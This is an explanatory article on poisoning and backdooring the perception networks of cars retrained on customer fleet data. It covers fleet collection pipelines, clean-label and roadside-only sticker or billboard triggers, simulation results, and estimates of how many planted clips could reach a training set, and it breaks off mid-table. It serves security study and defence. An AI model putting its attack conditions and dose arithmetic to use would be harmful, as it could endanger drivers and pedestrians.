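# Poisoning retrained vehicle perception networks through data collected by customer fleets

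## How does data from customers' cars end up in a retrained perception network?

A perception network is a neural network that turns readings from a car's cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, including where the lanes run, which signs apply, whether the light is red and who else is on the road. Driver-assistance and self-driving software uses that description to steer and brake. The network learns to tell cyclists from signposts by training on labelled examples, rather than by following hand-written rules. Each example pairs a recording with the answer the developer wants, such as a street photograph with a box drawn round each cyclist.

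Training is a search for good settings of the network's internal numbers, its weights. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x_i$ for a recording, $y_i$ for its label, and $L$ for a penalty that grows as the network's answer $f_\theta(x_i)$ departs from the label. Training looks for the weights that make the average penalty over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

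This formula counts misleading and good examples equally. It also means that a few examples can matter. Each contributes only one part in $n$, but if an object appears in only fifty of a million recordings, those fifty largely determine how the network treats it, because hardly anything else in the dataset moves the weights in a different direction.

Developers retrain perception networks because no initial dataset covers everything a car will encounter and because roads change. They add recordings, train a new version of the network and send it to the cars. When the new recordings come from cars already on the road, this cycle is a fleet data loop, which the industry calls a "data flywheel" or "data engine". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, defines it as a pipeline that catches wrong predictions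 and labelling errors in deployed systems, returns them for relabelling, retrains the network and deploys it again. The loop is also a security problem because the recordings show public roads, and people other than the developer can change what stands beside those roads.

### Poisoning, backdoors and robustness evidence

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained network behaves as an attacker wants. Suppose someone with access to the dataset deletes the boxes that label cyclists in several thousand pictures. A network trained on those pictures learns to treat cyclists as background. The developer would probably notice, since ordinary test drives include many cyclists.

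A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned behaviour that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when a chosen pattern is present. For example, a network might read stop signs correctly, except that it mistakes any stop sign with a particular yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. The sticker is the trigger, the object or pattern that activates the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about the sticker has no reason to test for it, and the network's accuracy on normal signs doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure how well such an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the network makes the attacker's chosen error. If the network misreads 150 of 200 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the rate is 75%.

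The crude way to plant this backdoor is to add pictures of stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit". The attacker needs control over the labels, and a person who looks at the pictures can see that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example is labeled correctly, so checking labels against pictures would reveal no mistakes. For instance, the sticker might appear on real speed-limit signs. Annotators would correctly label them as speed-limit signs, and the network might learn to treat the sticker itself as a sign of a speed limit.

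A scene-only attacker can change what cars see on the road, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, but cannot edit files or labels. The developer decides whether a recording of the sign enters the dataset, and under what label.

The developer can use two kinds of record to address these risks. Provenance is a verifiable record of which device produced a piece of data, when, and what anyone has done to it since. For a clip of a junction, this could be a signed entry naming the car, the minute of capture and each later crop or compression. Robustness evidence consists of tests, measurements or proofs showing that a particular network version resists specified disturbances or attacks. For example, a developer might photograph stop signs in fog, in low sun and under graffiti, and find that version 7 of its network classifies 98% of them correctly. That figure applies only to version 7, because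 retraining changes the weights and produces a different network.

### From the road to the developer's server

The fullest public description of the loop from car to server and back is *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent (EP 3 850 549 B1). Its inventor, Andrej Karpathy, was once Tesla's senior director of AI. The European Patent Office granted it in May 2025, but the application dates from September 2018. The patent describes a design, with almost every step qualified by "in some embodiments", and does not prove that Tesla's cars work this way now.

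In the patent's example, a car approaches a tyre lying in the road, and its cameras capture the scene during normal driving. The patent mentions eight cameras with a range of up to 250 metres. The perception network processes the images in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. The last layer outputs the network's final answer about lanes and objects, but the earlier layers contain more detail about the scene. In one of Karpathy's examples, the second-to-last layer outputs 64 numbers and the last only 32. If the network's training data included few tyres, its final answer may be wrong or vague, while the intermediate numbers still contain enough information to detect the tyre.

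A collection classifier, a small program in the car that decides which recordings to upload, reads those intermediate numbers. Karpathy calls it a "trigger classifier", a name that has nothing to do with the triggers of backdoors. In its simplest form it is a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$. If $h$ stands for the output of the chosen layer, the score is

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

with values near +1 for scenes that probably contain a tyre and near −1 for scenes that probably do not. The car compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a scene that scores 0.7 passes.

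Because the large network already describes the scene, the classifier needs little training. Karpathy mentions sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The trained classifier is small enough to send over a mobile connection without updating the car's core driving software. A classifier for cobblestones, another of the patent's examples, could begin gathering pictures within minutes. One car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

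The developer can require more than a high score before a car collects data. For example, a car might collect at most once every 30 minutes and only after 20 minutes of driving, or record tunnels only at dawn and dusk. Other conditions concern the weather, the steering angle, the brakes, or whether the driver has just switched the automation off. Collection can run whether the automation or a human is driving.

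The time limits reduce duplicates, but they apply to each car separately, so a hundred cars that pass the same tyre could still send a hundred recordings. Once a set number of cars (1 to 20 in the patent's examples) have reported from the same place, the server can also instruct others nearby to run the same classifier, or to upload their images whatever the score. Karpathy's reason is that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples will miss tyres seen from an awkward angle, and those images are useful. As a result, an object that scores highly and stays in one place can enter the pool many times, from many angles, without any employee having chosen that location.

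The car uploads metadata with the images. The patent lists the time, the location, the vehicle type, the classifier's score, the firmware version and identifiers for the network and the classifier that selected the images. According to the patent, the developer may anonymise location data and the scheme may require the owner's consent.

Other developers select data in other ways. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) notes that recording everything is infeasible, because ordinary scenes fill almost the whole stream and valuable ones are rare. It sorts the methods for selecting data inside the car by what they respond to. Rules respond to raw signals, as when a crash recorder starts at a certain deceleration. Semantic methods, which include Tesla's patented classifier, respond to content. Error-based methods look for a gap between what the system expected and what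 happened. All of these judge a scene by itself. A more demanding approach scores the scene against the dataset the developer already holds, so the hundredth similar tunnel scores lower than the first.

Hyundai appears to rely on rules to select data. The head of its self-driving software development says only about 1% of driving data is worth learning from, and the company finds that 1% through events such as hard braking and sharp steering, as 황 reported in *1%로 승부"···현대차, '데이터 플라이휠' 전략 고도화* (2026). The company also searches its collected data for scenes that are difficult for its AI, and is phasing in a recorder that saves notable events automatically, as 함 described in *연 700만대 판매가 AI 학습 자산으로?* (2026). A roadside object that makes drivers brake would satisfy the braking rule. A sign with an unfamiliar sticker probably would not, though a semantic classifier for signs might well flag it.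 Which recordings an outsider can influence therefore depends on the selection method, which developers rarely publish in detail.

### Selection, labelling, retraining and release

The tyre recording is now on a server with many others that may or may not show a tyre. In Karpathy's design, the threshold is deliberately set to let some mistakes through, and a person or a highly accurate network then confirms or discards each recording.

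More elaborate filters rank what is left. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, condense the common ideas into a single score for the value of a scene $s$:

$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s \mid \theta) + w_d D(s \mid \mathcal{D}_{train})$$

Here $R$ measures physical danger, $U$ the current network's uncertainty about the scene, and $D$ the scene's distance from the existing training data. The three $w$ terms are their weights. The score changes over time, since retraining may reduce the network's uncertainty about a scene. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers keep a tree of versions that links subsets of data to the networks trained on them, so that engineers can trace an improvement or a loss to the recordings behind it. Engineers could also use the tree to start investigating a suspected poisoning.

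It is worth noticing what the formula rewards. A strange object in the road is dangerous, uncertain and unlike the existing data, and it is all of these whether it fell off a lorry or somebody put it there. (Whether attackers can exploit selection on purpose is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

The next step is labelling, for which human annotators are accurate but expensive. Automatic labelling, in which an already trained network writes the labels, scales to millions of frames but introduces noise, misalignment and drift over time, according to Xu and colleagues. They recommend people for rare and dangerous scenes and machines for common ones. The automatic share can be large. In the pipeline that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, networks on the developer's side label objects, lanes, lights, signs and free road space in three dimensions, and other software checks the quality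 of the labels. Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, had already built a system that uses language and vision-language models to find a detector's failures, choose data, label it and verify the improved detector on generated scenarios. Whether a human or a network labels the data matters to a scene-only attacker, because the two may label the same stickered stop sign differently.

Some newer systems, including Hyundai's in-house Atria AI, are end-to-end, meaning they map sensor data directly to driving actions. Many end-to-end systems learn by imitating recorded human drivers, so the driver's behaviour serves as the label instead of a box round an object. But a number of end-to-end designs keep distinct perception stages inside the larger network, and those stages still need labelled objects and lanes.

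The developer then merges the tyre pictures into the existing training set, perhaps dropping some older images, and trains a new version of the network. In Karpathy's design, the developer also sets aside part of the fleet data for validation, so some of the data used to test the new version also comes from customers' cars.

Before releasing a network, a developer can test it in real cars in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data and makes predictions but does not control the vehicle. The available accounts treat shadow mode mainly as a way of finding errors to learn from. Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* (2021) puts it at the start of Tesla's cycle, where the car logs mistakes and engineers build a training set from them. In this account, the check before release happened in the data centre, where the network ran through the collected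 scenes repeatedly until it made no mistakes. Shapiro was writing for Nvidia, which supplied the processors, so the claim of no mistakes deserves some scepticism. Karpathy's patent describes no shadow-mode trial between validation and installation. Kia, Hyundai's sister brand, lists "deployment and validation in production vehicles" as a step in the cycle the group plans with Nvidia, but this wording leaves open whether the new network drives the car during validation.

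Release is the simplest step. The developer sends the new network over the air, or a workshop installs it during a service. The old collection classifiers may then stop working, because their input comes from a layer of the network that was replaced. In that case, the developer trains new classifiers for the new network.

In the patent, the developer trains the network offline and installs it, and the car only applies it. The patent's first claim describes the same order, in which the car sends sensor data and the remote system trains an updated network and returns it. If the car instead learned as it drove, it would adjust its own weights after passing the tyre, and its network would gradually diverge from those in other cars. Because training happens remotely, a planted object changes nothing in the cars that first record it, and the developer can catch it at any stage between upload and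 release. If nobody does, a single update spreads the altered behaviour to the whole fleet, including cars that have never been near the object.

### How much data, and from whose cars

Tesla has the largest published mileage figures. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*, gives an estimate of about 7 billion miles of real-road driving data by the end of 2025. Abbaspour and colleagues report over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Both numbers are second-hand. They need not conflict, because a fleet that size adds miles quickly.

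Waymo, the robotaxi company, had accumulated about 160 million kilometres by the middle of 2025, according to Lee. It uses its own vehicles rather than customers' cars, so it has far more control over who handles the hardware, but it cannot control what people leave at the kerb. A separate network, the Critic, flags poor driving, and Waymo feeds those episodes into a simulator for further training. Rivian, the American maker of electric cars, uses three-dimensional LiDAR data from customers' vehicles in its data loop, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, who do not give a volume.

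Hyundai is at an early stage of building such a data loop. Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million cars a year in about 190 countries, yet as of September 2026 the group was collecting driving data with about 40 dedicated vehicles. The trade publication WardsAuto reported after an investor presentation in August that the group plans to start collecting data from customers' cars with the Grandeur saloon in South Korea. The group will first use data from Hyundai and Kia cars for the in-car assistant and entertainment features, and it expects its volume of self-driving data to grow rapidly only from 2029.

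In the meantime, Hyundai will use the fleet of the Korean car-sharing company Socar under an agreement signed in November 2026, 함 reports. Socar's roughly 25,000 cars cover about 1.1 million kilometres a day. Their dashcams and communication units already gather video, position and steering angle, and Socar has collected about 220,000 records of accidents and other exceptional events. The partners plan to begin sharing Korean road data in early 2027, using cars fitted with separate sensor units. Socar's fleet drives about 400 million kilometres a year, more than twice Waymo's total up to mid-2025, but dashcam video contains much less information than data from a robotaxi's full set of sensors.

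Developers keep so little of what customers' cars record that mileage is a poor guide to how far one planted object could shift a dataset. According to Tesla's 2021 figures, the company had more than a million cars on the road and a training collection of about one million ten-second clips, totaling 1.5 petabytes. That is under 3,000 hours of driving, or about one clip per car. A thousand recordings of the same stickered sign would be a negligible share of billions of miles, but they would make up 0.1% of a million clips and probably account for almost everything the network learned about that sticker. Published mileages for 2025 and 2026 come without a count of training clips, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the same percentage for a current network.

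## Can someone poison the training data from the roadside alone?

Poisoning the training data from the roadside alone has worked in a simulator. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ruined a traffic-light classifier by changing what stood beside the lights, without touching a file or a label. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on real roads, where a planted object also has to get past a developer's selection, labelling and repeated retraining. The general idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* pointed out that people who manipulate the collection of training data can induce chosen behaviour in the model.

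### What a scene-only attacker controls

A scene-only attacker has no access to files or labels, cannot rewrite a car's software or send in fake recordings, and probably does not know how the perception network or the collection classifiers work. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish physical access to the surroundings or exposed sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, software or weights. Of these, a scene-only attacker has only physical access to the surroundings. Car owners who tamper with their own cameras or recordings have more access, and provenance checks mainly guard against them.

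*EnvTrap* (2026) describes a similar attacker in robotics. This adversary has "environment-only access" and can rearrange the objects in a room before a robot starts its task, but cannot add new objects or touch the robot's instructions, network or sensors. A roadside attacker has more freedom, since anyone can carry a new object to a junction. But poisoning is much less direct, because the attacker must cause errors in a network that does not exist yet, rather than make a robot err with the network it already has.

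For the clean-label attack with yellow stickers on speed-limit signs to work, all of the following must hold:

1. Cars from the right fleet drive past the sticker and record it clearly.
2. The cars upload the recordings, which depends on the developer's selection method.
3. The developer keeps the recordings for training and does not discard them as duplicates or as too ordinary.
4. The label suits the attacker, as the correct one does here.
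5. The network learns that the sticker means "speed limit", although it could recognise these signs perfectly well without it.
6. The association survives every later retraining until the attacker wants to use it.
7. The attacker shows the sticker again, this time on a stop sign, to a car that runs the altered network, and neither the driver nor a stored map corrects the mistake.

The conditions up to labelling decide how many useful recordings reach the training set, so the attacker can lose nine in ten and still have some left. Learning, survival and the second showing are closer to all-or-nothing. If each had even odds, the plan would work one time in eight. The attacker would also get almost no feedback along the way, because outsiders cannot see whether the recordings were uploaded or whether the developer kept them. They can only watch how updated cars behave.

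### Why not fool the deployed network directly?

An attacker could instead place something in the road scene that the current network already gets wrong, without touching the training data. Researchers call this evasion. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) explains that evasion is simpler than poisoning because the network under attack stays fixed, whereas a poisoner has to make a network learn the wrong thing while it is also learning from all its other training data.

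Black-and-white stripes could make an autonomous vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). *TwinIR* (2026) uses one or two near-infrared light sources at the roadside to distort the map of road edges that a car builds as it drives, and one version of the attack makes a bend look straight. Gupta and Passerone collect many more examples. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a mirror onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier identify it as an 80 km/h sign.

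These attacks need one visit to the roadside. A backdoor needs two, one to plant the association and one to show the trigger. This is the main argument against using a backdoor, since an attacker who has to return to the junction anyway could instead use an attack that works without poisoning the training data.

A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object, whereas direct attacks often depend on a pattern computed to confuse a network, which can look odd. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven common objects as triggers and contrasted them with the custom-designed objects of evasion attacks. An attacker might also pick something already common on the roads, so that nobody would have to return to place the trigger. But the network would then go wrong often, and the developer would probably notice. Fernández Llorca and colleagues similarly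 think poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is unlikely to reach production, and they consider backdoors the more severe threat.

The fleet data loop can also make a direct attack less effective over time. Developers want to collect examples of objects that make cars misjudge a scene, and once they have labelled such an object correctly and retrained, the next version may resist it. A clean-label backdoor does not have this weakness, because correct labels build the association it relies on.

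Poisoning therefore makes sense for an attacker who is willing to wait months for an inconspicuous trigger to work in many places, but there is little reason to use it to make one car miss one stop sign next week.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies cars that build maps from their sensors while driving, and notes that companies combine maps from many cars into a shared one. A roadside attack on one car could then put a false road edge into the shared map and mislead every vehicle that relies on it. As in the fleet route, cars that never saw the attacker's object would receive the error. But the false entry would affect only one place, and the network's weights would not change.

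### The Bait and Switch experiment

Patel and colleagues worked in CARLA, a driving simulator that lets experimenters change the scenery while a car is moving. They adapted ResNet18, a standard and fairly small image classifier with about 11 million weights, to label traffic lights as green, red or yellow. They trained it in town A on 10,400 images of each colour, recorded at 24 traffic lights. It classified 99.57% of test images correctly there, but only 65.51% in town B, which had 37 lights. That drop gave the imagined developer a reason to retrain locally. After retraining on unmanipulated images from town B, the network reached 98.25% in that town on test images that contained billboards, so the billboards did no harm as long as the network had not learned to use them.

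For the "bait", the attacker placed an electronic billboard next to a traffic light and showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The car recorded 12,400 images of each colour in this version of town B, from no more than 35 metres away. Every label gave the true colour of the lamp, since the attack assumes an honest, competent human labeller. But both the lamp and the animal now predicted the label, and the training penalty did not favour the lamp.

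For the "switch", after retraining, the attacker changed the pairing:

| True colour | Picture during retraining | Picture during the attack | Answer from a network that follows only the billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Dog | Cat | Red |
| Red | Cat | Fish | Yellow |
| Yellow | Fish | Dog | Green |

No colour keeps its original picture, so a network that relied only on the billboards would score zero. Random guessing among three equally common colours would score one third, as would a network that relied only on the billboards if the attacker swapped two pictures and left the third alone.

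This affects how to read the worst result, 33.89% with all 37 lights poisoned, which looks like random guessing but need not be. Suppose the network follows the billboard on a share $q$ of the images and reads the lamp on the rest with its usual accuracy of 98.25%. Then

$$0.3389 = (1-q)\times 0.9825, \qquad q \approx 0.66$$

Under this model, the network's output followed the animals about two-thirds of the time. Patel and colleagues report only accuracy, not which colours the network confused, so their results can't rule out less systematic errors or provide an attack success rate. In this pairing, a successful attack would make the network classify a red light as yellow, which is bad but not as bad as classifying it as green.

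The table below gives the network's accuracy under attack. Patel and colleagues ran separate sets of tests with the billboards at the same lights as during retraining, at different lights, and shifted by a few metres.

| Poisoned lights (of 37) | Share of lights | Same lights | Different lights | Billboards shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
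| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | not applicable | 35% |

Three billboards lowered the network's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Doubling the number from nine to 18 made almost no further difference, but going from 18 to all 37 nearly halved the accuracy. A likely reason is that the network still has to use the lamps when some traffic lights in its training data have no helpful billboard, but can rely on the animals alone once every light has one.

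The results at different lights matter most for a real attacker, because they mean that the network had learned something general about dogs, cats and fish rather than just memorising three street corners. The attack did not depend on those animals either. With other pictures at 18 lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%. Patel and colleagues say they ran the main experiment three times with randomly chosen lights, although they write five in the caption of their graph.

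Developers often retrain only the last layers of a network because it takes less computation, so Patel and colleagues also tested the attack that way, with 18 poisoned lights. Freezing most of the network weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 21% of the weights retrained, accuracy was 73.66% at the poisoned lights and 77.64% across the town. It fell to 65.66% and 69.90% with 42% retrained, and to 62.41% and 62.43% with all of them retrained.

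### How far the result carries over to real cars

The experiment tested whether the network would learn the association and whether showing the billboards again would exploit it. It assumed almost everything else the attack would need to succeed. A collection classifier did not have to select the images, and no developer discarded any. The network was also retrained only once in town B, so the experiment does not show whether the association would have lasted through another round.

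The dataset was also tiny and local. Its 37,200 images were recorded at 60 a second, so if the car kept every frame, they amount to just over ten minutes of video, or about 17 seconds per light. A developer who merged that footage with clips from many countries would train the network on thousands of other junctions where the lamp is the only clue. Patel and colleagues' network did much better when half the lights in town had no poisoned billboard, which suggests that such junctions help.

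The billboards also had to change in step with the traffic lights. On a real street, the attacker would need to control electronic displays at several junctions and track the signals for as long as the fleet was collecting data. Patel and colleagues suggest buying advertising space, and they note that billboards often stand near junctions, but an advertisement that changed with the lights would look strange. A printed sticker is far easier to put up, but it cannot match a label that changes every minute, so a network could only learn to associate it with things that stay the same, such as signs, lane markings or parked vehicles.

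The task was also unusually easy to disturb. The network appears to have received the whole camera image, with the billboard visible, and had to classify the signal as one of three colours. Many systems first locate the signal and then classify only that part of the image, which would exclude most billboards. Simulated streets don't have the dirt, glare and parked lorries that would hide a real billboard from some passing cars.

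The result still shows that a network can learn a false rule from correctly labelled scenes that an attacker has arranged, but the setting was about as favourable to the attacker as possible.

### Can a network learn a sticker from correctly labelled pictures?

The sticker attack looks more practical than the billboards, but it may not work. When an attacker controls the labels, a picture of a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" forces the network to rely on the sticker, because nothing else in the picture explains the label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that correct labels don't force the network to do this, so methods designed for false labels stop working.

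The mathematics of training shows why. In an ordinary classifier, if $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled answer, the push that a training example exerts on the score for that answer is proportional to

$$1-p$$

A network that already recognises speed-limit signs might give a stickered one $p = 0.99$, so the push is 0.01 and the correctly labelled picture teaches the network very little. If the attacker could mislabel a stop sign to which the network gives only $p = 0.01$ for "speed limit", the push would be 0.99, or 99 times as large.

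Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, ran essentially the sticker attack with faces. They photographed ten volunteers with and without accessories such as sunglasses. In the simplest version, they added correctly labelled pictures of one person in sunglasses to that person's training images, then checked whether the network would mistake someone else in sunglasses for that person. When the added pictures made up 5% or 10% of that person's images, the attack success rate was 0% for four of the five pairs of people tested.

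For the remaining pair it was 35% at the lower dose and 81.5% at the higher one. Even with no added pictures, the network made this mistake 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's everyday glasses resembled the sunglasses, so the network had partly learned the trigger before the attack. Removing the images with the strongest resemblance sharply reduced the effect. The same thing could happen on the road if, for example, many speed-limit signs in a region already carried a yellow maintenance label. But a scene-only attacker has no good way to find such coincidences, because nobody outside the company can see the dataset.

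The face result comes from one group's dataset of ten people, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and it may not carry over to traffic signs. Still, the contrast with Bait and Switch makes sense. When retraining began in town B, the network was wrong on about a third of the images, so those examples had a strong influence on the updates, and relying on the billboards was an easy way to reduce the penalty. If this explanation is right, an attacker has the best chance with things the current network handles badly, and a mature network's reading of ordinary stop signs is harder to corrupt from the roadside than its handling of a new kind of signal.

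Attackers succeed far more often when they can edit the image files. When Dao and colleagues added computed changes to the target's pictures, none of which contained sunglasses, success rates for the five pairs rose to between 85% and 100% at the strongest setting. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that needs control of 0.05% or less of the training data, with a trigger that also works as a physical object once the network is in use. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that requires no knowledge of the victim's network. Someone could print such a pattern, which makes the zeros above less reassuring, but in these experiments the attackers inserted it digitally into pictures they had chosen. A printed copy would reach the training set at whatever size, angle and brightness the passing cars recorded, and its effect under those conditions is unknown.

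Objects that merely resembled the trigger could set off some of Dao and colleagues' stronger backdoors. Lookalikes worked about half the time when the trigger was a fake beard, but almost never when it was sunglasses. This defect would matter more on a road than in an office. People would quickly notice a perception network that misread signs whenever something vaguely yellow was attached to them.

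### What later experiments have tried

Research on poisoned driving systems has grown considerably since 2020, but as of November 2026 no scene-only experiment seems to have followed Bait and Switch, in simulation or on real roads. The closest work covers individual conditions from the list. For example, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) set off a backdoor with real traffic cones in four real driving scenes. This is good evidence that a physical trigger can work when an attacker shows it again, but it gives no evidence that cones beside the road could have planted the backdoor.

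*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) also separates planting the backdoor from triggering it. Anyone with a car could trigger it by driving a particular path near the victim, but the attacker first plants it by altering between 5% and 30% of the training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) has a retraining cycle more like a fleet data loop, in which the developer periodically updates a model with data from deployed robots. The attacker gets in through a compromised logging system or an insider with permission to write to the data.

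*BadDreamer* (2026) illustrates why researchers keep assuming that attackers can edit the data files. The attack targets a network that predicts the next few seconds of driving video. The attackers insert an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four frames of a recorded drive and leave the later frames untouched, so the network learns that such riders vanish. An attacker who controls only the scene can produce only physically possible training examples. They could hire a rider in yellow, but a real rider would not vanish after the fourth frame.

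A full test on public roads would need a car maker's cooperation, which may explain why nobody has published one. A university group could still test most steps of the attack with a few instrumented cars, a private road and an open driving dataset. Until someone does, estimates for roadside poisoning must rely on one simulation and some arithmetic.

### How many recordings could a roadside attacker supply?

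The arithmetic is simple, though every input is a guess. Let $J$ be the number of junctions with a planted object, $v$ the number of times a day that cars from the fleet pass each one, $T$ the number of days and $u$ the share of passes that the cars upload. The number of recordings is

$$N = J \times v \times T \times u$$

If fleet cars pass each of three junctions 200 times a day for 60 days, and 1% of those passes are uploaded, the 36,000 passes produce 360 clips. Those clips would make up 0.036% of a training set of one million clips, roughly the size Tesla gave in 2021.

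That share is a little below the 0.05% in *Narcissus*, where attackers could craft every image, and more than 200 times smaller than the 8% of traffic lights that Patel and colleagues needed for their mildest attack. The 360 clips also all show the same three places, which limits their variety.

The upload rate is probably the assumption that favors the attacker most. If a million cars each passed 20 junctions a day and uploaded 1% of those passes, they would send in 12 million clips in 60 days, twelve times Tesla's whole 2021 collection, and a developer could not use them all. If it kept one clip in twelve, 30 of the attacker's clips would remain. But a campaign to collect this kind of object could upload far more than 1% of the passes at those three junctions. The effect of selection on the poisoned share needs separate analysis.

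The denominator matters just as much. A developer may train a network further on data from one region, or train part of it for one task. If all 360 clips belong to the smaller dataset, their share rises quickly, as these assumed sizes show:

| Training data | Clips (assumed) | Share of the 360 planted clips |
|---|---|---|
| Entire collection | 1,000,000 | 0.036% |
| Clips with traffic lights | 100,000 | 0.36% |
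| Clips from one town | 10,000 | 3.6% |
| Traffic lights in that town | 2,000 | 18% |

The dataset would have to shrink to about 4,400 clips for the planted clips to match the 8% share in Bait and Switch. A dataset that small is implausible for a general update to a global fleet, but not for a hurried adaptation to a new city with unfamiliar signals. The developer can produce a similar effect with the full dataset by repeating rare scenes during training. If each planted clip came up ten times as often as an ordinary one, the 360 planted clips would have the weight of 3,600.

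Concentrated training can also undermine standard defences against poisoning. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies networks that learn one task after another without keeping the old examples, where an adversary can reach the data for only one task. According to the paper, most standard defences suit this kind of training badly because they assume that poison makes up a small fraction of the data. The paper's adversary tampers with the data itself, which a scene-only attacker cannot do, but the defences would have the same problem at the bottom of the table.

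The number of poisoned clips may matter as well as their share of the training data. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model, a tiny fraction of its training data. If perception networks behaved the same way, diluting 360 clips in a larger collection would give less protection than the percentages imply. But an attacker can write anything in a text file, whereas the clips show real streets with correct labels, so we can't infer from the figure of 300 how many roadside clips would be enough.

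### Has anyone done it?

There is no known case. In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving autonomous vehicles, either in the media or in earlier research. They grade attacks by how close they have come to affecting cars on the road. Level I is an attack on the kind of algorithm used in driving when it is doing an unrelated task, such as recognising faces. Level II is an attack on a driving task, level III is a weakness demonstrated in a vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV is a reported vulnerability that affects a car on the road. Almost every poisoning attack they list is at level II, though one backdoor in lane detection reached level III on a small test vehicle. Bait and Switch would belong at level II by these definitions.

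Nothing made public between then and December 2026 seems to have changed the record. Upstream (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity to the car industry, counted 494 publicly reported automotive and mobility incidents in 2025. About two thirds came through the systems that connect cars to the internet and the cloud, and 44% involved ransom. According to TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026), Upstream's report lists training-data poisoning among the new risks from AI. TechTime describes attackers getting in through data stores and outside suppliers but gives no example of such poisoning happening to a car.

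Vehicles are missing from the broader history of data poisoning too. Two of the four prominent cases in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) are research demonstrations, one on datasets gathered from the web and one on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The case most like a roadside attack is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group of users with no more access than any member of the public fed it racist material, and within 16 hours it was producing such material itself. But Tay learned from its users in real time, without a developer selecting and labelling the conversations first.

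No roadside poisoning attack is on record, but one could have happened without anyone outside a company hearing of it. It would become public only if somebody traced a car's mistake back to particular training images and then said so. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that observers generally assume real-world failures of vision systems are benign, so most people would take a misread sign for an ordinary error. The failures they list also include no confirmed case of direct evasion, although evasion is much easier and researchers have been demonstrating it for years. Few people seem to have wanted to cause crashes by tampering with junctions, and this lack of interest may explain the absence of known poisoning attacks just as well as the difficulty does.

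## Which poisoning attacks on driving datasets have worked, and what access did they need?

Attacks that edit the training files directly have worked on lane detectors, traffic-sign readers and LiDAR networks. In one experiment, altering 20 of 3,626 images was enough. The poisoned networks usually kept almost all their accuracy on ordinary inputs, and in most of the experiments a physical object triggered the backdoor. But every one of these attackers could alter recordings, labels or the training process, none of which a scene-only attacker can do. How the results apply to the roadside route therefore depends on what each attacker edited.

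### Two traffic cones and a lane that bends the wrong way

A lane detector takes an image from the front camera and returns the lane boundaries as rows of points. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) built the first backdoor for such networks that a real object could activate. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an odd arrangement beside the lane. Two cones would not look suspicious, and the researchers found no such arrangement in common driving datasets, so the backdoor should not activate at every set of roadworks.

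Han and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest data supplier or labelling contractor who can slip some bad examples into the training data but does not know what kind of lane detector the developer will train. They therefore trained four kinds on the same poisoned data. They used TuSimple, a public collection of highway footage with 3,626 labelled training images.

In the variant with altered annotations, they pasted the cones into between 20 and 100 of those images and redrew a lane boundary in each so that it led into the next lane. They measured the damage as an angle. If $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ the true end of the visible lane and $P_t$ the end that the network predicts, the error is

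$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

The table gives the average error on 50 test images that contained the cones.

| Lane detector | No poisoning | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
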